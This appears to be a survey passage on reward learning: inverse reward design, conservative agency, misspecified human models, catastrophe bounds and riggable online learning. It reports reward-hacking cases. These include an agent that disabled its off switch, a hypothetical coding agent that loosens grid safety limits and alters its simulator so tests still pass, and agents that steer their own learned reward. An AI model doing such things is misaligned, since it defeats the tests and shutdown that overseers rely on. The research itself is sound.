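In the side-effect version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but the designer wrote the reward for maps without lava. In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors with three features each. Both identify every terrain correctly in training. In testing, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target, so a robot that relies on the second sensor heads for the lava. An IRD robot cannot tell from the training maps which sensor the designer's reward should depend on, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify. In both versions,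 the IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal robot.

These versions are easier than real problems, because real robots rarely have a ready-made feature for whatever the designer overlooked. In a harder test, each terrain produces a noisy reading of 50 numbers, none of them labelled "lava". The designer's intended values are +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One way to turn these values into a reward is to fit a linear function to the raw readings from 1,000 examples of the safe terrains. Because the examples include no lava, the reward that function gives lava is accidental. Many other weightings would have produced the same behaviour in training and would penalise lava heavily, and a robot that plans for the worst case takes them into account. The results were similar to those of the simpler versions.

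The designer can instead train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attach rewards to the labels. This was harder for every method, because when a map has several lava cells, the classifier is fairly likely to label at least one of them as a target. The IRD robot also did worse because it had to infer a reward on raw readings from behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those readings.

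The results are encouraging, but the tests favour the method in two ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planning rule by comparing options on the same two sets of features they used to test for side effects and reward hacking. A robot that never left its starting cell would also have had a perfect score, because the measure counts only contact with lava. In addition, no real designer took part. In the two simpler versions, a program picked the written reward at random.

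"Inverse Reward Design" openly describes the method's limits. A robot that avoids all unfamiliar terrain also avoids terrain that would be valuable. If the red cells in the table were gold, worth +10, the detour would leave the designer 12 worse off. The rewards are linear, and the prior has to include something close to the true reward, as in any method with a candidate set. A robot that saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue would probably have no such candidate. On the maps in the paper, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, a mixture of red and green light, so any weights that penalise both lava and grass also penalise the target. The simple error model treats the designer's mistakes as independent, but people may repeat the same kind of mistake.

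### Getting more evidence from the designer

One written reward reveals only what the designer wanted in one setting. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, ask the designer to write a separate reward for each of several training environments. Each has to work only where she wrote it. If the designer makes each choice independently, the evidence multiplies:

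$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the true weights and $\tilde\theta_i$ for the proxy written for environment $\tilde M_i$. If one environment has dirt and grass and another has dirt and gravel, the two proxies together can determine the weights of all three terrains, although the designer never had to consider grass and gravel together.

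This is the one branch of the work with substantial tests on people. Thirty participants tuned rewards for a grid world, and sixty did so for a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across both studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. Regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8% lower in new environments. To check whether part of this reduction came from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the task, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single joint reward. This improved its results, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

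The advantage of separate design depends on how the features are distributed across environments. In a grid world with five relevant terrains, separate design was clearly better when each environment contained three or four of them. The methods performed about equally with two terrains per environment, because every trade-off was easy, and with all five, because each environment was as hard as the whole problem. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path the robot was supposed to take, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted.

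The assumption of independence is more doubtful outside such a study. Reward A raised the robot's probability that the designer cares about the lawn from 0.5 to 0.64. Five such rewards from five environments, treated as independent, would raise it to 0.94. If all five reflect one habit, such as copying the same line of code each time, they provide little more evidence than one, and the robot is far too confident.

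*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) keeps a single training environment but asks the designer to choose between reward functions that the robot proposes. In its example, a program buys flights for a user who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best flight in training is a $7 nonstop. She tells the program to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, sees it pick the $7 flight and stops there. The program has not chosen an overnight flight over a daytime one in training, so nothing has reminded her to penalise overnight flights, and it buys a cheap one next time.

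Ordinary IRD can infer only that the $7 flight was best. The active version offers her two bad reward functions, one that would buy the $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparisons between poor options are very informative. Choosing the best of five proxies has five possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 complete rankings.

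To pick its next question, the program estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the true reward $r^*$:

$$\text{gain} = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\left[H[\text{answer} \mid r^*]\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Subtracting the expected entropy given $r^*$ keeps the gain low for questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the user herself would be torn. If two proposed rewards lead to equally good flights under every candidate, she is equally likely to pick either one whatever she wants, so the gain is zero.

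With simulated users, small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers. The program could also ask about simple linear rewards and infer a more complicated one that included interactions between features. But when it wrongly assumed the true reward was linear, its uncertainty fell and it still performed badly. The simulated users made errors at the rate the program assumed, so real users' answers would probably be less informative. Questions about one training environment also cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never occurs there. Mindermann and colleagues say their method, too, cannot learn about the lava in Lavaland.

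In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot tackles this by continuing to ask the user questions after deployment. It stores the environments it meets until it has a batch of, say, five, then selects one question for the whole batch, which the user answers separately for each environment. It plans cautiously until it has learned enough. In simulations on small grids, the robot identified the true reward after between 10 and 30 answers. With questions about a single environment, it came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. When each new batch introduced new features, it needed about 40 answers. However, the robot had a slot for each new feature from the start, as in the easier versions of Lavaland.

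Liampas also compared two ways of being cautious. One took the worst case over 10 or 100 sampled rewards. Taking more samples makes this method more cautious. If the posterior is bell-shaped, the lowest of 10 samples is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below. The other method subtracted a multiple of the variance from the expected reward, much as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does with the scores a reward model gives to a language model's answers. A multiple of 1 gave the best balance of safety and reward.

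Subtracting a large multiple of the variance from the expected reward produces what Liampas calls blindness to success, in which the robot stays near its starting point and ignores the goal. It can also lead the robot to choose a harmful act over a useful one. If the harmful act is certain to yield −5 and the useful one yields 5 on average with a variance of 1, a robot that subtracts 100 times the variance scores the useful act at −95 and chooses the harmful one.

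### Caution without learning

A robot can also be cautious without learning anything about the true reward. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, the robot optimises the written reward $R$ minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

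$Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of auxiliary reward $i$ the robot could still collect after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards are random numbers attached to states. They contain no information about what the designer wants, and the robot never revises them based on evidence, but in small grid worlds five of them were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The method works because most goals depend on the same things, so breaking a machine makes nearly all of them harder to achieve. Such a robot would avoid lava that destroyed it, since it could then pursue no goals, but it would infer nothing from its designer having tested it only on dirt and grass. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a robot that evades shutdown keeps more options than one that is off. Even so, the simplest version disabled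 its off switch in one test, where the penalty covered effects only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) got similar benefits in larger worlds with only one random auxiliary reward. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), however, measures of this type still work only in fairly simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world.

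### When the written reward fails in training

IRD depends on the designer's reward working in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that this assumption often fails, and that it fails in all of their test environments. For instance, a designer who wants traffic to flow might reward a high average speed. Self-driving cars can then score well by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps other cars off the highway. An IRD agent would take the blocked ramps as evidence of what the designer wanted.

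This misleads the agent more when $\beta$ is larger. Suppose the designer with the lawn cares about it but writes reward B by mistake. With $\beta = 1$, the robot's probability that she cares falls from 0.5 to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.5), or 0.19. With $\beta = 5$, it falls to about 1 in 11,000. IRD is therefore better suited to a reward that a designer has tuned until the behaviour looked right than to a first draft.

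Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, a person compares the behaviour that the current reward produces with that of a reference policy, such as an older controller. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise the score of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score some behaviour too highly. On a set of standard reward-hacking problems, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It keeps a single estimate rather than a posterior, partly because people may find it hard to state a prior over reward functions. But it can correct only behaviour that somebody has seen. A robot corrected this way would have to drive into lava, at least in simulation, before it learned to avoid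 it, whereas IRD is meant to make the robot avoid lava the first time.

The same problem occurs in language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of classic safety grid worlds into text, each with an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designer intended. In a world with a hazardous shortcut, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden one. The prompts described neither reward, so the gap doesn't show that the model read a written goal too literally. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap widened because the models settled on a point-earning strategy before discovering a safer one. In these worlds the observed reward misleads even during training, so IRD's assumption fails here as well.

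The assumption is more plausible for rewards that developers write in ordinary language. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging the answer to a prompt, such as correctness, completeness and safety. Developers use the resulting scores as a reward in training. A rubric is still a proxy, and *AMARIS* (2026) warns that training can exploit the gaps in an incomplete or overly coarse rubric. For example, a developer who writes a rubric for medical answers while looking only at questions from adults might not mention that children need smaller doses. A model that took the rubric literally would treat a child's dose as unimportant, while one that reasoned as in IRD would recognise that the developer left it out because the questions all came from adults.

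Nobody seems to have applied IRD to rubrics directly, and the normalising constant would be a serious obstacle. In Lavaland, the robot has to solve a small planning problem for each alternative reward, whereas for a language model each alternative rubric could require another training run. Treating the trained model's answers as demonstrations would avoid this. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does something similar, inferring a posterior over reward weights by comparing one language model's answers with a baseline's. A wide posterior indicates that many rewards would explain the answers equally well. But the method starts from the answers rather than from a written reward, so it doesn't use what the developers had in mind when they wrote the reward.

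## What human behaviour can reveal about a reward

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer writes a reward that works in training. Other methods make similar assumptions about how people push robot arms, give orders or choose between options. All of them need a model of how rewards affect behaviour, and that model has usually been Boltzmann rationality. One might hope an agent could also learn this model by watching people for long enough.

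Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone can't determine their reward function. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$. The agent observes only $\pi$, and every pair of planner and reward that produces $\pi$ fits the evidence perfectly.

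### One choice, three explanations

Suppose the delivery robot sees its user send a parcel to the office instead of home. Here are three pairs that explain the choice.

| Planner | Reward for office | Reward for home | Predicted choice | Where the robot should deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Office | Office |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Office | Home |
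| Habit: takes the office whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Office | Either |

Each pair gives the observed choice a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the pairs' probabilities unchanged. If each started at one third, delivering to the office has an expected reward of (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, the same as delivering to the home. The robot can now predict the user, but it still can't tell which delivery would help.

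Watching for longer doesn't resolve this ambiguity, which remains even when the agent knows the person's policy perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start. For any complete policy, one can write a reward that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. A rational planner with that reward would behave as the person does, but so would an anti-rational planner with the negative of that reward, or someone acting from habit with no reward at all. Ramachandran and Amir describe a milder case, in which several rewards could explain a rational expert's preferred action, but watching the expert in enough different environments would narrow them down.

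Boltzmann rationality has the same ambiguity for a single choice. Since $e^{\beta R} = e^{(-\beta)(-R)}$, a person with reward $R$ and a positive $\beta$ behaves exactly like a person with reward $-R$ and a negative $\beta$. Designers always take $\beta$ to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but not one derived from the data. A robot that settled on the anti-rational planner would predict each of the user's choices correctly but get the reward backwards, as Carey's faulty machine did because of its sign error.

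### Why simpler explanations are no better

When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Running a planner on its reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit pair is hardly more complex than the policy, because it adds only an instruction to ignore the reward. Useless explanations like this one are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's true reward from its opposite.

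Complexity depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0, but they would have to know the right pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the explanation that the person is just following a habit either. Another suggestion, requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, excludes the three pairs in the table but leaves mixtures of them, in which the person follows a habit in some states and a made-up reward in others.

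Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any pair a sensible person would endorse is considerably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify every bias exactly. For example, it would have to capture how irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change what people will pay for goods, an effect that seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Even if the sensible pair were as simple as the habit, a preference for simplicity would only produce a tie. If it is 100 bits longer, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it about $10^{30}$ times less likely than the habit.

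The agent needs normative assumptions, which are premises about rewards and reasonable behaviour that observation can't supply. A designer could exclude the anti-rational planner by assuming that people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse, and exclude the habit by assuming that the user would have acted differently if they had wanted something else. Nobody can test the second assumption by watching the user, because it is about wants the user doesn't have. People must share assumptions of this kind, because the theorem applies to them as much as to machines, yet they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

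An agent needs to know what people believe to infer their reward function from their actions, even if it assumes they are rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that loses only if he has four tens. She may want the money and think four tens are very unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has them. She acts rationally in both cases, but the two reward functions are negatives of each other.

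If Alice were a computer program, one could look at her code to infer what she wants. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she presumably wants money; if it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%, she presumably wants Bob. This inference works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

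Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the reward themselves. AssistanceZero's human model came from recordings of players whose building plans were known, so the researchers could study the planner separately. Researchers cannot assign people's values in the same way.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Once a designer has accepted some planner, a great deal of behaviour becomes usable. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of feedback, though not all, as approximately rational choices from a set of options. The designer has to specify the choice set $C$, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. If $\xi$ is a trajectory, the probability that the person chooses option $c$ is

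$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[R(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[R(\xi)]\right)}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality again, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over rewards. The table gives some of the cases.

| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two routes | Prefer the other | The two routes |
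| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | All the routes |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Push it any other way | The planned motion, bent to fit each push |
| Switches the robot off, or leaves it running | The opposite | Stopping here and finishing the planned route |
| Praises or punishes the robot | The opposite | What the robot did and what the person expected |
| Writes a reward function | Write a different one | The behaviour each reward produces in training |

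The last row of the table covers inverse reward design. The entry for praise reflects experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot based on how its performance compared with their expectations, so praise for a clumsy attempt may mean only that they had expected worse.

In the fourth row, doing nothing is evidence about the reward. Suppose a robot is about to roll across a flower bed and assigns a probability of 0.5 to its user minding. Crossing is worth −1 if the user minds and 1 if not, and stopping is worth 0. With $\beta = 2$, a user who minds leaves the robot running 12% of the time, and one who doesn't mind leaves it running 88% of the time. If the user does nothing, the robot's probability that they mind falls from 0.5 to 0.12.

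Even the state of a room can reveal what people want. If a carpet lies on the shortest way across and has no footprints, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too. Considering what else a person could have said also helps a robot interpret instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

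Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. In their tests, demonstrations were the most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments. They also suggest treating the user's choice of feedback as evidence. For example, if a user switches the robot off when they could have nudged it, this suggests that no nudge would have been good enough.

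### When the robot assumes the wrong options

If the user was in another room when the robot crossed the flower bed, they had no choice to make, and the robot should still give even odds. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors about which options a person was choosing between in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

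The robot can easily detect the error if the person does something it had treated as impossible, but otherwise it has no warning. To measure the harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava. They gave the person and the robot different random sets of possible routes, with 24 cases for each kind of error. The table shows the average regret, which here means how much less true reward the robot got than a robot that knew the person's real options.

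| Robot's assumed set | Person could take the best route | Only the robot's set has the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real set | 0.04 | Impossible |
| Larger than the real set | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Partly overlaps the real set | 0.00 | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The entries 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because the person picks the best route from either set, and exchanging the two sets turns each loss into an equal gain. The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In one such case, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model of the person's options included several shorter routes with even less lava, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys.

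Freedman and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a large set of options. If the robot's set includes all the person's real options, the person's choice usually beats at least one of them, so the robot can't conclude that they picked the worst thing available. But this only works if the person had at least two options. The shopper had noticed only one pack and the absent user could do only one thing, and in both cases the larger set is what misleads the robot. It would help more in those cases to check whether the person knew about the alternatives, which Freedman and colleagues also suggest.

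A random set of routes isn't a realistic model of human limitations, so another experiment used a plausible bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as an endpoint. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and instead demonstrated a long route with lava on it. The robot's regret was 0.67.

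### Harmless and harmful errors

The robot can also be wrong about parts of the behavioural model other than the set of options. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors matter when the robot has unlimited data. The person's behaviour comes from the true reward $R^*$ through some process $g$, but the robot assumes a different process $f$, so it settles on a reward $R_H$ that satisfies $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. An error is harmless in the strict sense if $R_H$ always ranks every policy in the same order as $R^*$, and in a weaker sense if the two rewards have the same best policies.

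| Model the robot assumes | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong $\beta$ | Any, if the best actions are always the likeliest and every action is possible |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | No simple description |

(Maximum causal entropy describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.)

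A wrong $\beta$ rescales the inferred reward without changing which option ranks higher, because behaviour depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the Q-values, and multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its Q-values by the same number. If a user sends 88% of parcels to the office, a robot that assumes $\beta = 2$ infers that the office is worth 1 more than home, while one that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ infers a difference of 4, so both prefer the office. The size of the difference still matters if the robot has to weigh it against a penalty on a fixed scale. The robot with $\beta = 0.5$ would accept a detour with a penalty of 3 to reach the office, but the robot with $\beta = 2$ would not. After a single choice, as in the earlier delivery example, $\beta$ also strongly affects how far the robot's beliefs move.

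The Boltzmann model also works for people who are careful about important decisions and careless about trivial ones, as long as their most likely action is always a best one. Someone who habitually puts off unpleasant tasks doesn't meet this condition. When the condition is met, the robot learns which policies are best, though it may not rank the rest correctly.

A robot that assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake a user's impatience for a weaker liking of the delayed option, and then choose badly for her. Suppose a user often chooses between an apple now, worth 10 to her, and a cake one step later, worth 12. Her discount factor is 0.8, so the wait reduces the cake's value to 9.6 and she slightly prefers the apple. A robot that knows what the apple is worth to her but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers from the same slight preference that the cake is worth only about 10.1. If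 it can later bring her either a cake or a pear worth 11, both without a wait, it brings the pear, even though she values the cake more.

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models guarantees that the robot will identify the best policies if it has the wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference. The same is true if the robot is wrong about where the person's actions lead. They point out that researchers usually choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, which raises a concern about much existing work.

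### How small an error can do damage

According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, data on ordinary behaviour is far more plentiful than human ratings because nobody has to label it. How useful this data is depends on whether a slightly wrong model of people leads to a slightly wrong reward. The theorems above don't settle this because they only distinguish rewards that are equivalent from those that are not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 0.5 is a very large disagreement. They proved that with any error in the discount factor, however small, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. An error in the transition probabilities has the same effect.

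The reason is that some changes to a reward leave no trace in behaviour. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. For a person with discount factor $\gamma$, these additions cancel along any path except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so the person acts as before. For a robot that uses $\gamma'$ instead, each step keeps a remainder of

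$$(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s')$$

If the factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, the remainder is 10, which would outweigh ordinary rewards of about 1. Any difference between the factors has this effect if $\Phi$ is large enough.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as bad. If a user sends 50.1% of parcels to the office but the robot's records show 49.9%, the robot ranks the two destinations the wrong way round. This matters little if the user barely cares where the parcels go, but the same percentages fit a user who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can rule out such reversals.

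These are worst cases, and one strange pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Rewards with hidden terms of 1,000 look contrived, and a designer could exclude them by considering only simple rewards, such as those that are zero in most states. Skalse and Abate accept that the inferred reward might then usually be close to the true one. Simplicity can help here because the designer has already fixed the planner. But the smaller set has to contain the true reward, and nobody has measured how often realistic errors lead to large mistakes. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other evidence.

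### How much information a safe proxy needs

Even with a perfect model of people, an agent can only learn as much about the reward as people communicate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound on how much they must communicate. The true reward $r^*$ is a random variable that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent information about $r^*$, which the agent uses to construct a proxy $\hat r$. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward, and if the designer sends a fixed-length message, it must contain at least that many bits.

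To define a catastrophe, the theory compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without any information usually does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A very capable agent that pursues a random goal may rearrange the world to suit it. Let $v$ be the average true reward from optimising the best goal chosen without information, plus half its standard deviation. A result is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set somewhere between $v$ and what the uninformed agent achieves. To reach the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

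$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right]$$

Here $p$ is a capable agent's best average chance of bringing about any one outcome. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a thousand turns out to be attainable, describing one safe outcome helps little, and the proxy has to rank safe outcomes highly in about a thousand different situations.

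The theorem has several conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward implies.
- The agent knows the environment and maximises the proxy without restraint.
- The true reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

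The last condition is the hardest to accept, because it means that an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this condition by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. In the formula, $p$ is then the chance of reaching a group, which may still be tiny if the groups are narrow. But if human values generalise well enough for the groups to be broad, a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a given group, and $1/p$ would be close to 1.

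The size of the bound also depends heavily on its parameters. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is far from prohibitive. The much larger figures in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* come from treating each outcome as a complete record of future events. Specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might need millions or billions of these outcomes. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, $v$ would have to be around $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. That isn't absurd if nearly all possible records are noise, but it is an empirical estimate that doesn't follow from the theorem.

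The paper's example is more persuasive than the estimate. A very capable coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but would have to anticipate all the others.

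A third theorem covers weaker optimisation, where the agent has to stay close to an uninformed policy. However few bits the designer sends, some combination of proxy and degree of restraint beats the uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others. The theorem doesn't specify how much restraint a designer should apply.

Reward uncertainty alone isn't enough to avoid the bound. An agent that has finished learning and maximises the average of its candidate rewards is maximising a fixed proxy. The same is true of an agent that scores each outcome by the lowest reward any candidate gives it. If an agent instead compares each outcome with its starting state, as an inverse-reward-design robot can, its objective depends on the environment and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover most deployed language models, whose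 parameters stay fixed after training and which don't explicitly maximise a reward in use, though some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did.

The largest omission is the case of an agent that keeps revising its proxy while it acts. People could then respond to what it does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, so the designer would not have to describe every safe outcome in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proposes this as a possible remedy but proves nothing about how well it would work.

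## When the agent can steer what it learns

An agent that keeps learning its reward while it acts can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but its actions also affect what it learns. Dewey's value learners score each possible future using the beliefs they would hold in that future, so they have no reason to protect a fixed estimate of the reward. This rule doesn't specify how those beliefs depend on events. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues prove in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) that some ways of specifying this let an agent choose its own goal.

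They define a reward-learning process $\rho$ as a map from each complete history $h$ of actions and observations to a probability distribution $P(R \mid h,\rho)$ over reward functions $R$. The agent then uses these probabilities to choose its policy by Dewey's rule. The rule does not require $\rho$ to be a sensible way of learning; for example, $\rho$ could be "adopt whatever reward the first person you ask tells you to."

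### Choosing whom to ask

The running example in "Pitfalls" is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the reward that the parent names. Suppose the agent can score 10 under the banker reward but only 2 under the doctor reward. (Armstrong and colleagues use 10 and 1.) It already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 2, so it asks the mother. If the doctor reward offered the higher score, it would ask the father. It learns nothing either way, because it already knew both answers.

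Now suppose that the right career is a fact about the world, settled before the agent acts, and that the parents' answers are evidence about it. An agent that knows both answers has already taken them into account. If it started with even odds and trusts the parents equally, the answers cancel out and the odds stay even whichever parent it asks, so it has no reason to prefer one question to the other.

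The motive also disappears when the agent doesn't know the answers but knows that one parent is biased. Suppose the mother always recommends banking when it is right, and recommends it 90% of the time when it is wrong. Starting from even odds, the agent expects her to say "banker" 95% of the time, which would raise its probability for the banker reward to 0.526. The other 5% of the time she says "doctor", and the probability falls to 0. The average of these probabilities is 0.95 × 0.526 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before the agent asked. The agent may still prefer to ask a parent whose answers are more informative, but it can't expect to shift its beliefs towards the easier reward.

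This protection depends on the agent using the same model to predict answers and to learn from them. If the designer's learning rule treats every parent as right 80% of the time, but the agent has found that the mother says "banker" 95% of the time, asking her raises the expected probability of the banker reward to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The agent can exploit this mismatch, which can easily arise when a designer writes the observation model by hand but lets the agent learn to predict people from data.

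### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected learned reward. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h,\rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after history $h$. The process is *unriggable* if, after every partial history, the expectation of $e_\rho$ over the possible complete histories is the same for all policies.

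A process is *uninfluenceable* if it learns about something that the environment has already settled. There must be a distribution $P(R \mid \eta,\mu)$ that links each possible environment $\mu$ to reward functions, such that

$$P(R \mid h,\rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its beliefs about the environment to move in a known direction, so the average of $P(\mu \mid h)$ over the histories that a policy might produce equals the prior $P(\mu)$. The expected probability of $R$ is then $\sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu)$, which doesn't depend on the policy.

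The converse is only partly true. Suppose the agent adopts the first answer it hears and considers all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely. Each parent is then equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the learned reward depends on which of them the agent asks, so no fact about the environment determines it.

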